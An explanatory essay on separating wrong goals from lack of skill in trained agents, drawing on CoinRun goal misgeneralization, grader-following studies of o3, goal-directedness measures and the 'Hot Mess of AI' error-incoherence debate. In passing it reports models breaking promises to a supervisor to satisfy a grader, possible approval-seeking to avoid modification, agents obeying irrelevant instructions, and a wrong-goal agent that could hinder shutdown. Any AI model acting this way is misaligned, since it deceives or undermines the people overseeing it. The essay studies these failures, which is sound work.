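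He looks like the score agent, but he may only have a poor memory. If a friend reminds him of the doctor's advice and he stops counting the cobblestones, he still wanted a healthy heart and had forgotten that the steps were a means to it. His failure was then incompetence, which a better memory would have prevented. If he says that he remembers the advice now but wants his 10,000 anyway, the number has become his goal.

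Reminding someone of a reason can work only if they once had it. An AI system may have learned to pursue a measure during training only because it correlated with reward. Its designers had a reason for wanting what the measure tracked, but the system may never have had one.

### Willingness to correct the proxy

A system wants the thing itself, rather than a high measurement of it, if it would correct the proxy on learning that the proxy had diverged from the goal. Unlike the score agent, the diamond agent would repair its judge. A system's past behaviour may not show which it wants, because the test depends on what it would do with information it may not yet have. The test does not place the ordinary thermostat beside the lamp in either group.

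A system that passes this test could still have the wrong goal. An agent that valued all clear stones would repair a judge that undercounted quartz. That would show that it uses the judge as a guide, but not that it wants what its designers intended.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models follow their developers or the *grader*, the automated process that scores their answers, when they learn that the two conflict. A model that follows the developers and one that follows the grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on invented documents that described a conflict. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed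 these preferences. The researchers kept these claims out of the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

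Højmark and colleagues also tested trivial preferences about coding style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the models sided with the grader more often as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to whatever was in the documents.

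The late version had learned that the grader disagreed with what its developers wanted, and it usually followed the grader. By the criterion of correction, then, it was not using the grader merely as a guide to what they wanted. But approval may not have been its final goal either. Højmark and colleagues note that their method cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change what a model believes approval will bring it, as well as what it believes will earn approval.

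## Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill in a trained agent

The versions of o3 that broke their promises could have kept them, so breaking them was evidence of their goals. When an agent lacks the skill to do something, its failure is much weaker evidence, because it would have failed whatever its goal was. To explain why a trained agent fails in a new situation, researchers therefore need to know what it could have done as well as what it did.

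### Two dimensions of robustness

A system is robust if it keeps working when conditions change. Engineers usually put a single number on this, such as the drop in score between familiar and unfamiliar tests. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, argues that there are two things to measure, because an agent's skills may or may not carry over to a new situation, and so may its objective. For an agent that has learned to collect a coin at the end of a game level, and now meets levels with the coin elsewhere, the combinations are these:

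| | Objective carries over | Objective does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Skills carry over | Collects the coin from its new place | Runs skilfully past the coin to the end of the level |
| Skills do not carry over | Heads for the coin and falls into a pit | Heads for the end of the level and falls into a pit |

Treating the robustness of an agent's skills and the robustness of its objective as two dimensions, rather than one scale, shows that more robustness isn't always better. Skills that carry over to a new situation are useful only if the objective carries over too. Mikulik suggests that we might sometimes prefer an agent to become totally confused, since a capable agent with the wrong objective could, for example, hinder attempts to shut it down.

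Mikulik acknowledges that there is no obvious way to measure either dimension. A drop in reward is easy to detect, but it occurs in three of the four cells. The two agents in the bottom row are especially hard to tell apart because both end up in a pit.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran the original moved-coin experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, aiming to produce the failure in the top right cell. They used CoinRun, a video game that generates new levels automatically. The agent starts on the left and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin worth a reward of 10. The coin lay next to a wall at the far right during training and was moved to a random reachable place for the test. The agent still avoided the obstacles on its way to the wall, and did so consistently across ten training runs.

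The researchers counted it as a failure of capability if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin but reached the end of the level. Failures of capability were rare. Goal misgeneralization was common when the coin had never moved in training, but it became much rarer when the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, and rarer still with more randomization. In a replication, Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin at varying positions in only the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere.

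The share of coins collected would not have revealed the problem, because it could be mistaken for a sign of moderate skill. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the trained agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and not to get stuck. In one level, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

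In their slides, Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a pure failure of capability, which they produced by changing the contrast of the agent's view of the game. Like the thermostat beside the lamp, that agent fails because of what it perceives.

The two kinds of failure can also occur together. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, describes a maze where the agent earns rewards for opening chests and uses up a key on each one. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect them all. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. The agent had the wrong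 goal when it collected surplus keys, and it pursued that goal badly when it chased the pictures.

How much variety an agent needs in training depends on the task. In another maze, where the reward was cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept relying on the location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains how a wrong goal can survive even when training includes some evidence against it. In the paper's terms, a level is *distinguishing* if an agent that perfectly pursues the proxy can do badly by the true goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and one level in a hundred is distinguishing. An agent that goes to the corner every time then scores at most 0.01 below the best possible average. If training stops once the agent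 is within 0.02 of that average, the wrong goal may never be corrected.

Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels where the agent's score falls furthest below the best possible score. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing levels where the cheese is away from the corner. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization. In their experiments, existing versions reduced it but did not always eliminate it. The method needs a reward that is still correct in the unusual levels, so it would not help with a misspecified reward.

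### A definition, and what it leaves open

An agent that flails about at random also earns little reward, and Langosco and colleagues wanted a definition that would exclude it. They distinguish *agents*, which pursue a goal, from *devices*, which follow some rule without optimizing anything. Let *τ* be a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in one run. They compare two probabilities:

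*p*<sub>agt</sub>(*τ*) = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> *p*<sub>agt</sub>(*τ* | *R*) *η*<sub>agt</sub>(*R*)

*p*<sub>dev</sub>(*τ*) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *p*<sub>dev</sub>(*τ* | *d*) *η*<sub>dev</sub>(*d*)

The first sum runs over possible reward functions *R*. Each term multiplies the prior plausibility of that reward, *η*<sub>agt</sub>(*R*), by the probability that an agent pursuing it would behave this way. The second sum does the same for possible devices *d*. The goal has misgeneralized if the reward in the new environment is low and, on average, *p*<sub>agt</sub> is larger than *p*<sub>dev</sub>.

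Koch and colleagues tested this definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using trajectories they generated to imitate each kind of failure. They assumed beforehand that agents and devices were equally likely. The probability that an agent had produced the trajectory was 0.9999 when it led directly to the goal's old position and 0.07 when it wandered at random.

Taken literally, the definition is too broad. An agent that runs straight for the coin in every level but dies at the last jump gets a low reward, and its behaviour is clearly directed at a goal. It therefore meets both conditions, although its goal is the right one. One also has to ask which reward best explains the trajectory, and the same mathematics can be used to answer that. A newer definition, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), includes this check by requiring the agent to be robustly capable at some other goal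 while doing very badly at the intended one.

That work also considers an agent trained on labels that are always correct. The agent could learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human would give, and no training example can show which it learned. The two predictions would differ only later, for instance on computer code written to mislead human reviewers.

Finding the other goal can be difficult even in CoinRun. The agent might have learned to move right, or to move towards the wall at the end. Koch and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "move right" was the better description. But the agent's network also had a second part, the *critic*, which learned to estimate how much reward would follow from each situation. Its estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall,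 and they didn't clearly depend on whether a coin was present. The two parts had therefore learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin, so it is a simplification to say that this agent had a single internal goal.

### Contraception and two kinds of wrong goal

Human evolution is a similar case. Langosco and colleagues point out that people tend to care more about food or love, which used to be good proxies for genetic fitness, than about how many descendants they have. Better contraception helps the couples who use it get what they want, but it lowers their genetic fitness.

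Soares objects to the word "misgeneralization" partly because primates were never trying to spread their genes. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* describes two AI systems that both make people happy during training, by telling jokes and buying flowers. The first cares about a concept of happiness that differs from ours in extreme cases. When it becomes powerful, it locks people in cells and fills them with opiates. The second has never cared about happiness. It has several drives, such as for energy and memory, which happened to balance during training in a way that pleased people. With more power, the balance changes, and it pursues things that involve little happiness of any kind.

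Soares argues that these two failures need different solutions. The first system needs a better concept of happiness, while the second needs to care about such a concept at all. Contraception resembles the second case. Soares worries that people who confuse the two will dismiss both as a lack of skill that a smarter system would overcome.

Commenters disagree about whether these are two kinds of failure. One thinks a single wrong goal and a mixture of many differ only in degree, since the AI has the wrong goal either way. Another, who co-wrote the CoinRun paper, says the first case is misspecification, because if the system was rewarded for making people happy, and drugged people count as happy, it is still doing well at its training objective.

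That reply works only if the reward has a definite value for drugged people in cells. CoinRun's reward meets this condition because it is a program that returns a value for any level. But trainers who reward jokes and flowers may never have considered the cells, so there may be no fact about what reward they would have given. The same commenter concedes that extending a reward function beyond the training situations is "generally sketchy".

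A third commenter defends the term by saying it refers to a *behavioural* goal, meaning whatever goal best predicts what the system does. An image classifier may seem to recognize huskies when it really recognizes snow, and we can say it misgeneralized without asking what it was trying to do. This is a reasonable defence of the word, but it doesn't answer Soares's point about solutions. Both AI systems had the same behavioural goal in training, and anyone trying to repair them would need to know what produced it.

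### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from skill

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem of inference is worse than CoinRun suggests. They were interested in how an AI could learn what people want by watching them, but the result holds for other agents too. They describe behaviour as a *policy*, *π*, which gives the agent's action in every situation. The policy comes from a *planner*, *p*, applied to a reward function, *R*:

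*p*(*R*) = *π*.

The reward represents what the agent wants, and the planner contains all its rationality, biases and mistakes. The difficulty is that many different pairs give the same policy. Suppose an agent can go left or right at each step and always goes right. At least three pairs explain this:

| Planner | Reward for going right | Reward for going left | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Right |
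| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Right |
| Fixed: goes right whatever the reward is | 0 | 0 | Right |

Three agents behave identically in every situation. The first wants to go right and is perfectly competent, the second wants to avoid going right and is as incompetent as possible, and the third wants nothing. More observation would not help distinguish them, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy.

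The fixed planner is compatible with any reward, including a reward for collecting the coin. A defender of the incompetence thesis can therefore always say that the CoinRun agent wanted the coin but was very bad at getting it, and can explain away any other wrong goal in the same way. An AI that guesses one of the compatible rewards and maximizes it for somebody also cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

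When explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Suppose the shortest program for the policy alone is a million bits long. Every compatible pair needs roughly that many bits or more, because running the planner on the reward gives back the policy. But the three strange pairs need only slightly more than a million. The fixed planner, for example, is the program for the policy plus a short instruction to ignore the reward. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

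A sensible account of a person is probably longer because it has to specify how much each bias affects each decision, for example why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this information is not in the policy, because people from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about which decisions are irrational. They only conjecture that the sensible account is longer. They show more firmly that simplicity does not separate a sensible explanation from its exact opposite, since reversing both the reward and the planner adds only two minus signs. Both results assume a reasonable programming language, because the correct answer could be very short in a language invented for that purpose.

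Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what agents are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People must share many of these assumptions, because they often agree when they judge one another's mistakes. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* makes the similar point that the theorem only rules out dividing behaviour into goals and skills without additional information. Researchers can often obtain such information by fine-tuning a system (training it a little more) or changing its instructions.

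These experiments help because we also assume that an agent's skills are fairly stable across goals. Without that assumption, a sufficiently strange planner could account for the new behaviour too. If an agent can jump over a pit to reach a wall, we expect it could jump over the same pit to reach a coin. An anti-rational planner, or one that fails only when the coin is the goal, would violate this assumption.

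### Changing the agent or its situation

Researchers can learn which goal an agent is pursuing by making two possible goals conflict. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* with the language model GPT-OSS-20B, which had to find its way to a goal square on a grid. The model made more mistakes on larger and more cluttered grids, as we would expect if it was limited by skill. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference.

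On some grids the model needed a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Lack of skill alone would not explain why so many of the mistakes were in that direction. The key did little to hurt the model's performance in that test, since it still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs.

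Arghal and colleagues also trained *probes*, small programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity, to reconstruct the model's map of the grid. The reconstructed map can help separate errors of perception from other errors. If a model walks to the wrong square because its map puts the goal there, it is pursuing the right goal with bad information. If the map is correct and the model goes elsewhere, the fault is in its planning or its goal. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it.

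Inspection also has limits, because a goal that researchers find in one part of a network may not be the one that controls the agent's actions. Somebody who had examined only the critic in the CoinRun agent, for example, would have expected the agent to stop at the permeable wall.

If a little further training makes an agent succeed at a task that takes much longer to learn from scratch, the agent probably already had most of the skill. Armstrong and colleagues' second CoinRun agent is an example. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, used levels with moved coins, without any reward, to generate two possible goals: reaching the right-hand side and getting the coin. A person chose the coin. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps, compared with the standard agent's 200 million, and its success rate was 71.70%, compared with the standard agent's 59.13%. So little training is unlikely to have taught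 it to run and jump, so much of the improvement probably came from correcting the goal. The remaining failures could be due to lack of skill or to errors in the reward that ACE inferred.

Fine-tuning can also damage skills, and the damage can look like a change of goal. A model that remembers facts less well may give more false answers without being less honest. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning, therefore also tests capability and flags any model whose score has dropped by more than five percentage points. It also compares models that went through similar training on different content. These models should lose about the same amount of skill, so if one misbehaves much more, the content is the likely cause. The models trained on harmful content did change more, but models that lost more capability also tended to show larger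 changes in behaviour.

### Testing the parts of a task

Another approach is to test each skill a task requires separately. *DistressBench* (2026) grades how language models reply to people in crisis. A reply that leaves out something important looks the same whether the model could not provide it or did not think it worth including. For each criterion a model had failed, the researchers therefore showed the model a reply that met the criterion and asked which reply was the better message to send. In a separate condition, they stated the criterion and asked which reply satisfied it.

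Of the lost marks, 85.0% came from cases where the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but did not consider it better. Only 4.1% came from cases where the model could not tell the replies apart even when given the criterion. Most of the failures therefore reflected different standards rather than an inability to recognize what the graders wanted.

However, recognizing a good reply is easier than writing one. When the researchers gave models their own descriptions of what had been missing, the new replies met the criterion only 53.2% of the time. Some models may have had both the wrong standard and too little skill to meet the right one.

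An audit of coding agents shows how hard it can be to classify such failures. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), agents had to work out what a project really required from incomplete instructions and other evidence. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts by twelve models:

| Main reason for failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Replaced a documented rule with one of the agent's own | 25 |
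| Ran a check that displayed the fault, but did not fix it | 21 |
| Fixed the reported example but not the underlying rule | 11 |
| Followed the owner's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10 |
| Never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| Broke something that had worked before | 4 |
| Stopped functioning sensibly | 24 |

The first five rows, which make up 72 of the 100, are failures to use evidence about what the owner wanted. They should not all be counted as wrong goals, because some may be incompetence. An agent that fixes only the reported example may be trying to do what the owner wants but reasoning badly about what that is. An agent that sees the fault and leaves it alone is harder to explain as incompetent, though it may have failed to take in the result. The last row mostly concerns small models, which lacked the skill to get far enough for the question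 of alignment to arise.

### How much of their skill language models use

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned tests of component skills into a measure. They define *goal-directedness* as a model's tendency to use the resources and abilities it has for a given goal. If *π* is the model's policy and *c* its level of skill, the score is

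GD = (E[*R*<sub>*π*</sub>] − E[*R*<sub>0</sub>]) / (E[*R*<sub>*c*</sub>] − E[*R*<sub>0</sub>]),

where E[*R*<sub>*π*</sub>] is the model's average result, E[*R*<sub>0</sub>] is the average from acting at random, and E[*R*<sub>*c*</sub>] is the best average possible with that level of skill. A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its skill, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

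In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. A tower of two randomly chosen blocks averages 15 cm. Suppose a model could average 17 cm with its most careful measuring, but actually averages 16.5 cm. It has gained 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75. A second model that is worse at measuring, and could average at most 16.5 cm, scores 1 if it reaches that height. Both models build equally tall towers, but the first scores lower because it doesn't use all its skill.

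To measure each model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested it on the parts of the task separately. They asked it to estimate the height of a single block, recorded its errors, and ran 10,000 simulations of how tall its towers would be if it always measured that accurately. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four or five blocks and 30 runs for each setting. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the environment interfered with their actions.

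Most models did not make full use of their skills. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the arrangement.

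The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across the main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable. This ranking differed from the ranking by performance. On the task that combined planning with building, no model performed perfectly, but the two leading models scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their skills allowed.

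A model might do worse on a larger task because it involves a longer conversation. Everitt and colleagues checked this by leading the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length was not the main explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it remained well short of what it could have achieved. Encouragement does not teach a model to measure, so at least part of the shortfall was not due to lacking that skill.

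The measure depends on the model being able to combine the parts of the task. If it can measure and build but cannot work out that it should measure first, a low score reflects poor planning. Everitt and colleagues read the records and found that the models nearly always identified the right approach, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

A low score can show that weak skills do not fully explain a failure, but it does not show which other goal was responsible, because it measures only effort towards the goal in the instructions. For example, developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short or to finish quickly, and both aims conflict with taking many measurements. Such a model could be quite competently pursuing a mixture of goals that includes the height of the tower.

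Newer studies compare how capable agents are with how closely they keep to what the user wanted. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), more capable models kept closer to what the user wanted, but differences in capability accounted for only 43% of the variation between models on GDPVal, a set of professional tasks, and 50% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A component unrelated to capability accounted for another 39% on each, though the statistical evidence for it was weaker on GDPVal.

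*No More, No Less* (2026) tested agents that came across some instructions they needed for the user's task and others that were irrelevant to it. The agents often carried out both. GPT-5.5 was the most capable model in the comparison but had a comparatively low alignment score, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored nearly as well on alignment as on capability. An agent that completes the task and then does something nobody asked for has the skill to do the task, and a more skilled version might only do the extra work better.

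## Measuring consistent and inconsistent errors in language models

A skilled agent with the wrong goal should fail in much the same way every time, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. An agent with the right goal but too little skill may fail differently on each attempt. If this holds for language models, comparing a model's mistakes across many attempts at the same task should give some clue to their cause.

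Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *The Hot Mess of AI* to find out whether more capable AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing goals nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal.

### The hot mess hypothesis

The phrase comes from an earlier blog post by one of the researchers. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) noticed that many arguments about dangerous AI assume a superintelligent system would be *supercoherent*, meaning it would pursue a consistent goal far more single-mindedly than any person or institution does. Sohl-Dickstein proposed instead that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be.

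To test this, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Some of them listed 60 machine learning models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. In every category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

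The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. A crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand fewer of its actions. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical forum post by RobertM, also observed that the instructions combined two questions: how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour, and how far the entity undermines itself. A thermostat does well on the first question because it has one simple goal, while a person with many unrelated goals does badly even if they pursue all of them skilfully.

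Less coherent agents can still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested measuring an agent's effectiveness by multiplying its total ability by the share of that ability it applies coherently. If ability triples while that share halves, the agent still achieves one and a half times as much.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues replaced the raters' opinions with a standard piece of statistics. Suppose a system attempts the same task many times. Its *bias* is the difference between its average result and the correct one, and its *variance* is the average squared distance of its results from their own average. Together they make up the average squared error:

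error = bias² + variance.

*Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

It runs from 0, when the system makes exactly the same error every time, to 1, when the errors cancel out on average. Three thermostats that should keep a bedroom at 20°C illustrate the range:

| Temperature on four nights | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
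|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 16, 16, 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 16, 20, 16, 20 | 18 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 16, 24, 16, 24 | 20 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |

The first and third thermostats have equally large errors, but only the first is wrong in a predictable direction.

Statisticians often use the same formula to compare models trained separately on different data. Here the variance is across repeated runs of one model.

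### Thirty attempts at every question

The main experiments used reasoning models from the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which contains graduate-level science problems, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. They also tried to fix bugs in real software for SWE-Bench and answered questions about their attitudes to safety, such as whether they would accept being switched off.

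Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples and sampled three answers per set. For SWE-Bench, they ran each model 30 times on each of 500 tasks and recorded which automatic tests its program passed.

The clearest result was that, on all the tasks, the frontier models' error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. In an open-ended version of the safety questions, where no answer counted as correct, the researchers measured only how much the answers differed in meaning. With few exceptions, the answers varied more when the models reasoned for longer. In one extreme case, when asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt.

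Models can also reason for longer when they are given a larger reasoning budget, a setting that developers offer. A larger budget improved performance and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that it helps models notice and correct their mistakes.

### Larger models

The results for model size were mixed. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on the groups that needed little reasoning, and their remaining errors were more consistent. They also made fewer errors on the group that needed the most reasoning, but those errors were less consistent because bias fell faster than variance. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not on the hardest MMLU questions.

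In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was shaped like a long, narrow valley, and the optimizer always took a step of the same length in the steepest downward direction. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned to predict each step from the optimizer's current position. They then took 2,048 steps of their own from each of 4,096 starting points.

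The larger networks had much less bias than the smaller ones but only somewhat less variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the networks learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably. Variance here measures how the final positions differed between starting points, which is not quite what it measures in the other experiments. The networks always took the step they rated most probable, so repeating a run from the same point would have given the same result.

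RobertM argues that the study overstated the evidence about size, because in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly on the fifth. Sohl-Dickstein replied that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings. Those two were the 2023 opinion survey and the small networks in the valley, while the results for language models, the third setting, were mixed. The evidence supports Sohl-Dickstein's more careful statement that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent.

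### Averaging the answers

Combining several attempts is a simple way to reduce inconsistent errors. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, as statistical theory predicts, and the bias stayed the same.

Averaging four independent attempts by the second thermostat in the table would reduce the variance from 4 to 1 and leave the squared bias at 4. The total error would fall from 8 to 5, and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Averaging would not reduce the first thermostat's error, because it is wrong by the same amount every night.

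This works for science questions, which a model can answer many times before anyone relies on the result. An agent that deletes a company's database usually cannot undo the deletion and try again. Hägele and colleagues expect variance to build up over a series of actions unless something corrects it.

### A share of the error says nothing about its size

RobertM mainly objects to the ratio itself. If a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, almost all its error is variance. RobertM asks why that should reassure anyone that the model will not coherently pursue harmful goals. Sohl-Dickstein replies that having mostly variance would be a much better situation, because any unintended goal would differ between copies of the model and change over time.

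That answer is fair when the bias is so small, but error-incoherence can also rise while the bias grows. If the squared bias increases from 10 to 20 and the variance from 5 to 30, error-incoherence rises from 0.33 to 0.60, even though the systematic part of the error doubles. Similarly, on GPQA, both bias and variance were higher on questions that took more reasoning, and error-incoherence rose because the variance increased faster.

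The ratio can also rise because a model improves. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers represent each answer as a list of probabilities. If A is correct and a model chooses A half the time and B the other half, its average answer is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), while the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). Measured by squared distance, the squared bias and the variance are both 0.5, so error-incoherence is 0.5. If the model learns to choose A 80% of the time and B the other 20%, error-incoherence rises to 0.8, even though its wrong answers are still always B.

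For their main results, Hägele and colleagues used a different distance measure, based on KL divergence, and they report similar trends with both. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, point out that on the study's measure the bias is zero whenever a model's most common answer is correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer in 40% of its attempts can therefore appear almost completely incoherent. Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the raw data with more conventional measures of consistency and found that larger models were more consistent on most of them.

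The name of the measure caused some of the disagreement. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* called it "incoherence", which suggests muddled thinking in general. In the discussion of RobertM's post, one of the researchers agreed that this was confusing and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term for the subject. The researchers later adopted "error-incoherence" and revised their blog post, and Sohl-Dickstein apologized for its sloppy parts.

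### Long reasoning or hard questions

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so the apparent effect of length may be an effect of difficulty. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thinks the result was predictable, because harder tasks produce more mistakes but there is no particular reason for them to produce more misaligned goals. Mistakes would therefore make up a larger share of failures on harder tasks.

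Hägele and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. For each question, they split the model's attempts into those longer and those shorter than its median length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. Both halves came from the same questions, so differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain the result.

One critic offers another explanation. A question may have only one wrong answer that seems plausible after brief reasoning, but several that seem plausible after a long argument. Suppose a model is right half the time whether it reasons briefly or at length. If its wrong answers after brief reasoning are always B, its error-incoherence is 0.5 by the squared-distance measure. If its wrong answers after long reasoning are split equally among B, C and D, it rises to 0.67. The difference would then come from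 the question, and would not show that long reasoning had made the model less stable.

The correlation still holds under this explanation, and it may be enough to predict how a model will fail on long tasks. But reducing the scatter requires knowing its cause. If long reasoning itself causes it, shorter reasoning might help, whereas if the questions cause it, the model would need to get better at answering them.

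### Several causes of inconsistency

When long tasks do make a model less consistent, they may do so in several ways. A coding agent can lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier. It can fail to look up a fact that would have warned it of danger. Or it can have all the relevant information and still weigh two conflicting values differently on different occasions. The critic who distinguished these cases suggests repeating the instruction just before the decision, and then giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more information. Failures that persisted after both changes would more likely come from the agent's values.

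Nobody appears to have run this test on the study's data. Some of these faults also may not produce variance. For example, an agent that never looks up the warning will make the same mistake every time, which counts as bias.

Errors may also accumulate. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined agents that took between 20 and 200 steps in software engineering, computer use and scientific work. One wrong step made the next about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. If the first mistake occurs at a random step, two runs of the same agent with the same goal could end very differently.

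Graham and colleagues add that a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because it has no preference. They wrote 175 short questions intended to exclude both, such as whether it is safe to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times and had another language model group the answers into incompatible positions. An even split between two positions counts as two, and an uneven split counts as between one and two. The 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question.

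This casts doubt on how much we can conclude when a model changes its answer about being disconnected, since the question may have been unclear or the model may have had no settled view. It does not refute the results on GPQA, where the questions have definite answers and a model has no reason to be indifferent between them. Graham and colleagues also designed their test to detect only glaring contradictions.

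They found that models fine-tuned on narrow, often harmful material contradicted themselves much more. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions. Asked 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities. It had also lost 16 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, so lost ability could explain some of the inconsistency. But other fine-tuned models lost none of their mathematical ability and still contradicted themselves more than the original. Such a model may have no stable internal goal against which to judge its competence.

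### A consistent error can come from the right goal

Hägele and colleagues associate bias with misalignment and variance with incoherence, but neither match is exact. For example, someone who always forgets to carry the one when adding makes a consistent error, which is entirely bias, even though they are trying to find the right total.

| | Same error each time | Different errors each time |
|---|---|---|
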